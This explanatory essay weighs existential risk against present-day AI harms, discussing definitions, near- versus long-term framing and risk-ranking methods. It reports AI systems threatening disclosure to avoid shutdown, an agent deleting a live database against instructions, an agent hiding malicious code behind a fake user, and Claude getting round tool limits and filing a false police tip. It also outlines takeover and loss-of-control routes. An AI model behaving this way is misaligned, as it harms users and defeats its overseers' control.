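# How Much Weight to Give Existential Risk in an Account of AI Harms

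## AI harms, existential risk and the dispute over emphasis

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people. Fraudsters use it to imitate voices, government agencies have relied on it for decisions that ruined families, and chatbots confidently give wrong advice. Some researchers think that much more capable systems could also wipe out humanity, or leave it permanently and drastically worse off. Anyone writing a general account of AI harms has to decide how much room to give that possibility. Experts disagree about this, sometimes bitterly, partly because people use the same words to mean different things.

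### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is damage that somebody or something actually suffers, and it need not be physical. *Name it to tame it*, a paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A woman whom an AI hiring system rejects because of her race has therefore suffered a harm in the full sense.

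An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, in which harm actually occurs. Two cases from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) show the difference. The incident occurred in July 2025, when an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, deleted a company's live database although its user had asked for a pause in code changes. The hazard appeared in tests by the AI company Anthropic, which placed models from several developers in fictional companies. Some of the models threatened to disclose sensitive information to avoid replacement or shutdown, but nobody was harmed because the people and companies did not exist.

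*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The OECD defines it the same way and gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a bigger risk if many people live nearby. Strictly, damage that has already happened is not a risk, but few writers keep to this usage. Much of the literature uses "current risks" for harms that already have victims, so the reader has to work out from the context whether a writer means harm that might happen or harm that already has.

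### From local harm to existential catastrophe

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, sort risks by how many people they affect and whether humanity could recover. Individual and local harms stay contained, as when a self-driving car crashes, a lender's software disadvantages an applicant, or a city's traffic system goes down. They call a risk catastrophic once it affects roughly 10% of the world's population over a wide area, with recovery still possible. Their historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

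That high threshold is a convention. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a harm can be far more than local and still not count as catastrophic. Other writers set a different threshold or none at all. The World Internet Conference puts catastrophic and existential risks into one category, for consequences that are widespread and "difficult to reverse". This is unfortunate, because the meaning of "existential" depends on the difference between difficult and impossible to reverse.

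The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002, defined it as a risk where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He later placed such risks on a grid of scope and severity, which Grey and Segerie reproduce. Scope runs from a single person to almost all future generations, and severity runs from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are in the corner where both are highest.

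Toby Ord, also a philosopher, more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens it. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes both definitions, along with Ord's caveat that the word "humanity" does not exclude the value of other animals or of whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) distinguishes three forms of existential catastrophe by the permanent state each leaves: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change (unrecoverable dystopia).

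The word "extinction" is too imprecise on its own to define existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Dying out early would be the catastrophe.

A disaster that killed a million people would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense of mass damage from which humanity could recover, though it would fall below Grey and Segerie's threshold unless it also hurt hundreds of millions of survivors. It would not be existential under any of these definitions. In a world of eight billion, all but about one person in eight thousand would survive, and they would still have the farms, libraries and governments that recovery requires. Even a far higher toll would not necessarily make a disaster existential, since Europe recovered from the Black Death.

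An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. If a regime took over the whole world without a single death, no later generation could undo the takeover, and life under it had little or no value, humanity would have lost its future prospects. Because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, Grey and Segerie conclude that only prevention helps.

### Harms today and routes to catastrophe

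Present-day harm is damage from AI systems that is already occurring and documented. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded messaging campaigns in which criminals use AI-generated voices of senior US officials to gain access to people's accounts and money. Other people use AI to make sexual images of women and girls without their consent. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes how the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud on the basis of AI risk profiles and pushed them into poverty. General-purpose chatbots fabricate facts and give misleading advice, and some users of "companion" apps grow lonelier.

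Accounts of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe rely much more on argument, because no such catastrophe has happened. Three routes come up often.

**Loss of control** is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues say this requires systems with capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the chance. The propensity could come from misalignment, an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Misalignment can start by accident. In a toy experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*,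 argues that the same fault might be deadly in a far more capable system. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources, so a system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction, and to hide the problem until it could resist successfully.

**Deliberate misuse** can cause harm even when the AI works as designed. The standard example is an engineered pandemic. AI could help one person or a small group design a pathogen and do laboratory work that used to take a team of experts. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A pandemic would be existential only if it killed everyone or left survivors who could never rebuild. Grey and Segerie consider the probability of a collapse without recovery extremely low, so most of the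 misuse people fear is a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one.

**Permanent concentration of power** would also work through people. A government or company that held the most capable systems could use them to watch a whole population and replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, until no one could remove it. This route leads most directly to Ord's dystopia.

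### Two research traditions

Two research communities formed around these problems. AI ethics researchers work mainly on harms from existing technology, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and intellectual property violations, and the energy used in training, while AI safety researchers work mainly on what happens once AI systems can rival humanity for control. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, calls the difference one of emphasis.

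AI safety and AI ethics research have different origins and methods. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this worry into an engineering agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that scores well without doing the task. Some of the field's money and people came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of the two literatures. Bias, fairness and software that manages workers are distinctive topics of the ethics papers. The safety papers' distinctive methods include examining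 a model's internal workings and monitoring the reasoning text it writes before it answers.

Ethics and safety researchers can interpret the same failure differently. A health system used an algorithm to direct care towards the patients who needed it most. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of need, and because institutions had historically spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. To an ethics researcher, this is an injustice. An institution adopted a tool that continued old discrimination, particular people went without care, and somebody should answer for it, even if the software did exactly what its specification required. A safety researcher notices that the system pursued a measurable proxy instead of its designers' goal, and wonders what the same mistake would do in a system that nobody could switch off. Brauner and Chan use the case to make this second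 point. Both interpretations are right, so there is reason to doubt that the two fields study separate things.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that many definitions of AI safety confine the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, and it argues against any sharp disciplinary boundary between those harms and lesser ones. Researchers are still socially divided, and mostly write papers with their own side. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had thought the two terms nearly synonymous before he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, but he reported that the communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this is an exaggeration, though a smaller one than one might wish.

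### The extinction statement of 2023

The dispute became public in the spring of 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied from the ethics side three days later. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. Both sides worry about concentrated power, but Gebru and colleagues want regulators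 to deal with it as an abuse happening now, while safety researchers fear that it could become permanent.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement did not mention present-day harms, but the press release called it crucial to address them. The preamble in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also acknowledged a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" before explaining that experts found the most severe ones hard to talk about.

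The day after the statement appeared, fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, published a criticism of it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It adds that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This argument does not address the view that Brauner and Chan, who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, set out that August. They argued that the danger might be a decade or two away, and that twenty years is little time to build the global institutions that could handle it.

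The journal *Nature* joined the dispute in late June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people can worry about two things at once, and that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They added that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule the risk out. Price and Connelly were hardly neutral, since Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director. They still have a good case against dismissing the risk, but they do not try to settle how many pages or how much money it should receive.

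Much of the rest of the dispute was cruder. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Hinton said that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he granted that those were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström had expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, usually with the charge that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. This may have had less to do with temperament than with press attention, since the existential risk side had the headlines in 2023 and so had little reason to ask its rivals to step back.

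The dispute continued after news coverage moved on. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) urged policymakers and researchers to focus mostly on more urgent harms, partly because AI progress had slowed, a premise that has since held up poorly. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference still ranked crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and assigned existential risk to "forward-looking assessment". It also warned that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

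## What "near-term" and "long-term" can mean

By assigning existential risk to "forward-looking assessment", the World Internet Conference treats it as a subject for later. Many writers do the same by calling bias, fraud and privacy violations "near-term" issues and extinction a "long-term" one. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that these labels, which seem to refer to dates, conflate four different scales, and that researchers misunderstand each other as a result.

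### Four scales

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four scales, which they call capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. Capabilities refers to how advanced the AI is, from systems people already use to hypothetical ones that outperform humans at nearly everything. Impacts refers to when AI's effects on society arrive, which could be this year or several generations from now. Certainty is how well anyone understands those effects, and extremity is how large they are. An issue can fall anywhere along each scale.

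Writers often define "near-term" on one scale and "long-term" on another. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on dates and the second on capabilities, so an issue can fit both. Police forces are already grappling with voice-cloning fraud, for example, and better AI could make it much worse.

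Capabilities and impacts both relate to time, while certainty and extremity have more to do with why people choose one problem over another. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng was arguing from certainty when he said that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars: nobody has set foot there, so nobody can do anything useful about it yet. The largest possible effects are usually speculative, so people who insist on solid evidence mostly end up studying smaller ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension contributes a lot to the divide between the two sides.

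Their example of people arguing past each other dates from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote an article denying Bostrom's claim, in his book *Superintelligence*, that superintelligent AI threatened humanity. Etzioni relied on a survey suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon, but Bostrom's claim was about how extreme the danger was, not when it would arrive. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed that superintelligence was imminent.

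Prunkl and Whittlestone think Bostrom and Etzioni really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and had much chance of succeeding. The survey could not settle that, because a reader could accept every number in it and still side with Bostrom on the grounds that preparation might take decades. Even someone who expected superintelligence next year could agree with Etzioni that current research on it is a waste of effort, because nobody knows what would help.

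### Four cases

The labels do worst when an issue is near on one scale and far on another, and this happens a lot.

Suppose a bank uses present-day software to score loan applicants, and the software marks down people from poor districts. Fewer families there buy homes, and their children inherit less. The bank then trains its next scoring system on records in which those families look like bad risks. The technology is near-term, but the inequality could last for most of a century. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect this combination of current AI and distant effects, because people who think about the distant future mostly think about advanced AI. For that reason, both focused much of their own research on it.

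Paul Christiano's November 2026 warning is the reverse case. Christiano developed the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that anybody who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or shortly afterwards. Even if they survived, he said, human self-determination would end.

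Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the coming year alone, about 10%. He was talking about systems far more capable than today's. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he said that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government might exist within a year. On Christiano's dates, an issue that is long-term by the capability of the systems involved could be near-term by the calendar.

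Some of his evidence came from existing systems. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he described an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable.

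Anthropic disclosed a milder set of incidents on 9 October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

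Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the oddest of these incidents. In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, it filled in the form to say that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October.

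Anthropic says that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company still cut off web access in all its internal tests. This makes sense if the behaviour worried the company more than the damage did. Anthropic calls most of the incidents "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A more capable system with the same habit could do far more harm. But working around a limit on a web tool falls far short of resisting shutdown, and the incidents look more like Claude trying too hard to finish an assigned task than trying to gain power.

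The last case is a gradual growth in dependence on AI. Hospitals, courts, banks and power companies hand over one decision after another, each time because the AI is cheaper or faster. The employees who made those decisions retire, and nobody trains replacements. No single handover is alarming, but after some decades people may be unable to run their own institutions without AI.

| Case | How advanced the AI is | When the impact falls | How certain it is | How extreme it is |
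|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased loan software | Already in use | Immediately, then for decades | Rejections are measurable, the effect on later generations is a projection | Serious for the families, far from existential |
| Takeover within three years | Far beyond today's | Soon, then possibly for ever | Disputed and without precedent | Existential if permanent |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Already in use | Immediate and brief | Documented, but the lesson for later models is unclear | Minimal |
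| Slide into dependence | Today's, with gradual improvements | Over decades, with no clear starting date | Individual steps are familiar, the end point is speculative | Anywhere from inconvenient to existential |

None of the four is entirely near-term or entirely long-term. Claude's website incidents come closest to being purely near-term, but they attracted attention mainly because of what they might imply about later models.

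Christiano's warning also shows a weakness in the scales. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention early in their paper that people sometimes use the labels for how long an effect lasts, but duration has no scale of its own, so the impacts scale has to cover both when an effect begins and how long it continues. For example, the effects of a takeover in 2029 would begin soon and might never end. Permanence distinguishes an existential catastrophe from other disasters, so a writer who gives only the starting date leaves out the most important fact about it.

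### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

The slide into dependence is the hardest case to place on the extremity scale, because nothing dramatic has to happen for a very long time. Ord's account of existential catastrophe seems to exclude it, because he uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed, and not for a series of events whose combined result is bad.

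*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a "decisive" view, in which an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips, which eliminates people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gas emissions work similarly, since each one seems minor but together they may permanently change the climate.

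Her main example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have polluted public debate so thoroughly that rational discussion is nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

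A healthy society could probably cope with any one of these problems. Kasirzadeh argues that they would make each other worse, because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another, so damage to one can spread to the others. Once the system is fragile enough, a modest shock could bring it down. AI ethics researchers already study most of these harms, which is why she thinks the accumulative view could reconcile the two camps.

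Dependence on AI could do the same kind of damage. If a fault or an attack disabled the AI systems that ran a country's hospitals and power grid, the country would face about a month of severe disruption if people still knew how to run them without AI, but might never restore power if they had lost those skills.

The weak point in this account is the step from "very bad" to "unrecoverable". Societies have become poorer, more frightened and worse governed many times, and most of them eventually recovered. Kasirzadeh needs a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, but she leaves the evaluation of such thresholds to other work. Without one, her scenario is a plausible route to a catastrophe, but she only asserts that the catastrophe would be existential.

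Her definition also requires a triggering event, which gives a defender of the decisive view an easy reply. The 2040 scenario includes AI-designed pathogens. If one of those destroyed a weakened civilisation, the defender can say that the pathogen was the existential risk, and that the earlier troubles were what Ord calls risk factors, conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one.

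This objection seriously weakens the idea that there are two separate types of existential risk, but it weakens Kasirzadeh's practical point much less. If the same shock would destroy a brittle civilisation but only damage a robust one, then making civilisation less brittle is a way to prevent the catastrophe, whether we call the shock or the brittleness the existential risk. How much brittleness today's harms add remains an open question, and a writer who cites the accumulative view to show that bias or misinformation is itself an existential risk has skipped it.

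Dependence could also cause people to gradually lose the ability to change how anything is run, even if nothing collapsed and the hospitals and the grid kept working. The International AI Safety Report calls this passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they trust AI systems too much or because the decisions are too fast and complicated to follow. The report contrasts this with active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, for example by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown.

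"Active" and "passive" describe how people lose control, while "decisive" and "accumulative" describe how the damage unfolds over time. An active loss of control is often decisive, and a passive one is often accumulative. Christiano's takeover, for example, is active and fairly sudden, and the slide into dependence is passive and slow. But an army could passively leave its missile launches to software that no officer checks, and one error could then start a nuclear war in an afternoon. A misaligned system could also actively but gradually gain influence over twenty years, because a sudden move would alert people.

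Passive loss of control can also make the active kind easier. An AI system needs an opportunity to undermine human control, and a society gives it one by handing over its hospitals, banks and power grid. Whether passive loss of control is existential by itself depends on whether people could reverse it and how bad life under it would be.

### The labels as names for communities

People also apply the two labels to each other. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum described a split between "presentists", who say attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who say it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI. Readers can tell from such a label whom somebody works with, and are tempted to guess that person's views as well. Prunkl and Whittlestone blame the idea of two opposed camps for mistakes like Etzioni's.

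*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a network study from December 2025, tried to measure how separate the safety and ethics camps are. Its two researchers collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and counted as pure safety, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and counted as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 were mixed. The researchers classified each author in the same way, by pooling the keywords from all of that author's papers.

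Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links connected people in the same camp. If these authors had chosen their co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would have been roughly half. The method creates some of this gap, because two people who write a paper together both receive that paper's keywords, which makes them look more alike.

The study describes the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. This is hard to reconcile with its own count, in which 51% of these authors had matched keywords from both lists. The percentages for the whole network and for each camp are consistent only if every link in the calculation is between authors labelled "safety" or "ethics". The study must therefore have either assigned the mixed authors, who are the majority and matter most to the question, to one of the two camps or left them out of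 the calculation.

The study's abstract also says that just 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the detailed results give a similar figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because any such network depends on a few prolific people for its connections.

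A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Even this calls for some caution, because only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers can do so.

Keywords are a crude way to sort research. The safety list contains "testing", "validation" and "explainability", which could appear in a paper on almost anything. An audit of a hiring tool for gender bias would count as mixed if it mentioned validation. On 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the keywords had a false-positive rate of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which camp the rest went into. The study also leaves out journals and preprints, where researchers publish much of their work.

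So the division is real, but the study probably exaggerates how sharp it is. The study also doesn't support calling one side "long-term". Its safety keywords include "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in the text a model reads) and "safety filters", all of which concern products people use now.

### What to say instead

Prunkl and Whittlestone let writers keep the two labels but ask them to specify whether they mean the AI's capabilities or its effects on society, and to state the beliefs behind their priorities. In a general account of AI harms, it is usually easier to drop the labels and describe the specific risk. "Near-term risks such as bias" could become "discrimination by loan software already in use, which may hold families back for decades". "Long-term AI risk" could become "a takeover by systems far more capable than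 today's, which Christiano thinks could happen by 2029". These phrases are longer, but readers can tell what each one means and what evidence would count against it. Writers who use the labels for groups of people can instead say "AI ethics researchers" or "AI safety researchers".

Reasons need the same treatment, because people can share a priority for different reasons. One researcher may study biased software because she believes that society should help its worst-off members first, and another because he thinks superintelligence is a century away. In 2020 both would have counted as "near-term" researchers. If Christiano's dates turn out to be roughly right, only the first will still have her reason for the choice.

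## What it means to treat a risk in proportion

Almost everyone in the dispute over AI harms could agree that an introduction should treat each risk in proportion, because this leaves open what the weight should be proportional to and which resource people are dividing. For example, someone can consistently want most AI safety research to go into preventing a takeover and most consumer warnings to be about fraud.

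### Proportional to what?

An obvious way to treat a risk in proportion is to weight it by its expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a banking chatbot has a common fault, with a 50% chance of costing 1,000 customers £100 each, and a rare fault, with a 1% chance of costing a million customers £100 each. The expected harm is £50,000 for the common fault and £1 million for the rare one. By this measure, the rare fault deserves twenty times the weight, although it will probably never cost customers anything.

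Ranking harms by urgency can give a different order. A fraud campaign that doubles in size every week is urgent because each week of delay adds victims. Brauner and Chan argued that a harm decades away can also be urgent if preparing for it would take that long.

Many writers would rather weigh a risk by the strength of the evidence for it. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor recorded about 2,700 of them in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Press coverage affects these totals, so they may not have risen at the same rate as the harm. Such a count would be useless for existential risk, since it would stay at zero until the catastrophe.

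*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on managing AI risks, points out that being unable to measure a risk does not show that it is high or low. Evidence still matters, mainly as a reason to assign a higher or lower probability. But someone who lowers the probability because the evidence is thin, and then further reduces the risk's weight for the same reason, has counted the thin evidence twice.

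Marginal benefit is how much harm one more unit of effort would prevent, given what people already do. A big risk may deserve little extra money if nobody knows how to reduce it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 AI risks in two scenarios, one in which institutions carry on as before and one in which they take cost-effective precautions.

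Without new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for competitive races between developers. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With precautions, the figures fell to 12% and 7%. Weapons and cyberattacks were the bigger risk in both scenarios, but precautions seemed to lower the risk from races by at least as much. The difference between the two drops is too small to base a policy on, and Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether a larger drop means that a risk is easier to reduce or only that its starting estimate was higher.

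People can also have a claim because somebody wronged them. The Dutch state owes compensation to the families whom its tax authority falsely accused of fraud, even if paying it prevents no future harm. The OECD's 2026 guidance on responsible AI applies this idea to companies. A company that causes a harm should stop and repair it, while a company connected to the harm only through a supplier should put pressure on the supplier. Expected harm doesn't reflect this distinction, because it is the same whoever is at fault.

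An approach built on rights and remedies can give some support to prioritising extinction risk, although one might expect it to favour present-day harm. In a 2012 guide, the United Nations human rights office tells companies that cannot fix everything at once to start with the most severe impacts. It judges severity by how grave an impact is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. Extinction would score as high as possible on all three criteria. Under the guide, a low probability alone does not justify giving a severe impact lower priority.

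Present victims have a strong claim under the same guide, because it also prioritizes harms that delay would make irreparable. Its example is unfairly dismissed workers, who may have to move away for new jobs before anyone reinstates them. But this rule sets the order in which a company deals with its own impacts. It would be unworkable as a way to divide a whole society's resources, since anyone could claim priority by imagining a worse disaster.

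### A share of what?

A risk can need little of one resource and a lot of another. Voice-cloning fraud needs very little space in an introduction, because a writer can explain how it works in one sentence and advise readers in the next to hang up and ring back on a number they know. Dealing with it may still take a lot of money, because police have to trace gangs across borders and banks may have to refund victims.

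Sexual deepfakes call for regulation more than research, since a legislature can ban people from making and sharing them without any new science. Loss of control is nearly the opposite case, because no technique guarantees control of a superintelligent system. A law can demand tests or forbid the most dangerous projects, but it cannot require developers to use a technique that researchers have not yet found. Loss of control could therefore deserve a much larger share of research funding than of legislation.

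Governments have to divide their spending between risks, but a single regulation can address several. For example, a duty to report serious incidents can cover both a biased loan system and an agent that evades its restrictions.

The amount of space a text gives a risk is easy to confuse with how alarming its tone is. A textbook can spend twenty calm pages on AI takeover because the argument is long, and a bank can put one alarming line about fraud on its home page because customers are losing money today. Tone should depend on how confident the writer is and whether readers can act in time. If a writer thinks a takeover has a 5% chance, the tone should reflect that probability, however many pages the explanation takes.

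### Ranking by likelihood and impact

The standard rule in risk management is to rank risks by how likely they are and how much damage they would do. NIST, which defines risk much as the OECD does, tells organisations to manage their highest risks first and most thoroughly. It warns that trying to eliminate every risk wastes scarce resources. This is sensible advice for a company that has found forty faults in a hiring tool and can fix only five this month.

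ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard better known as ISO 31000, is looser than this rule suggests. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and lists six factors for analysing a risk: likelihood; consequences; complexity and connectivity; timing and volatility; the effectiveness of existing controls; and the analysis's sensitivity and confidence levels. It does not require multiplying likelihood by impact. Under the standard, organisations should balance the benefits of a response against its cost and disadvantages, and consider their obligations as well as the economics. This stops short of advising them to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, which is what Saeri and colleagues cite it for. ISO confirmed this edition in 2023 and has since marked it for revision, and NIST is updating its framework too.

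Ranking risks by likelihood and impact shows which risk is larger, but not where effort would do more good or whether anyone could recover. For example, a certain loss of a thousand lives has the same expected death toll as a one-in-eight-million chance of losing all eight billion, but only the second could leave nobody to rebuild.

A risk ranking also depends on whose losses it counts. ISO measures risk against an organisation's own objectives, so harm to strangers enters mainly through the organisation's obligations and the views of the people it consults. An AI company cannot lose more than everything it owns, even if its product does far more damage to the rest of the world, so a ranking that is reasonable for the company could greatly understate the risk to everyone else. The experts in the Delphi study saw a similar mismatch. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable,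 but assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments.

The rule works least well when nobody knows the probability. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, especially when their consequences would be severe, and recommends combining several techniques. NIST drops ranking in the worst cases. It says that if severe harms are already occurring, significant ones are imminent, or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. This treats present-day harm and catastrophic risk as equal reasons to stop. But NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so a developer can decide that a 1% chance of catastrophe does not count as "present".

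Many organisations apply the rule with a risk matrix, a table that crosses a few levels of likelihood with a few levels of severity. Suppose a matrix rates a risk "medium" if it is either likely and mild or unlikely and severe. A 60% chance of ten deaths and a 5% chance of a million deaths could both be "medium", although the expected number of deaths is six in the first case and 50,000 in the second.

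In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is often true of AI harms, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Cox also concluded that resources cannot be allocated effectively based on a matrix's categories.

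Severity scores can hide differences in the same way. On the Delphi study's scale of one to five, false information and dangerous AI capabilities averaged nearly the same, at 3.44 and 3.49. But the experts gave false information a 13% chance of a catastrophic outcome and dangerous capabilities more than 21%. The top level begins at a million deaths, so a disaster that killed two million people and one that killed everyone would both score five. The scale is reasonable for comparing 24 risks, but not for deciding how much weight existential risk deserves.

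### The urgency-and-consequences grid

The writing group for the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* came from Chinese institutions, but one of the three co-leads was from Cambridge. Companies and universities from several countries also contributed. The publication leaves out military uses of AI, so it doesn't cover risks such as an accidental missile launch.

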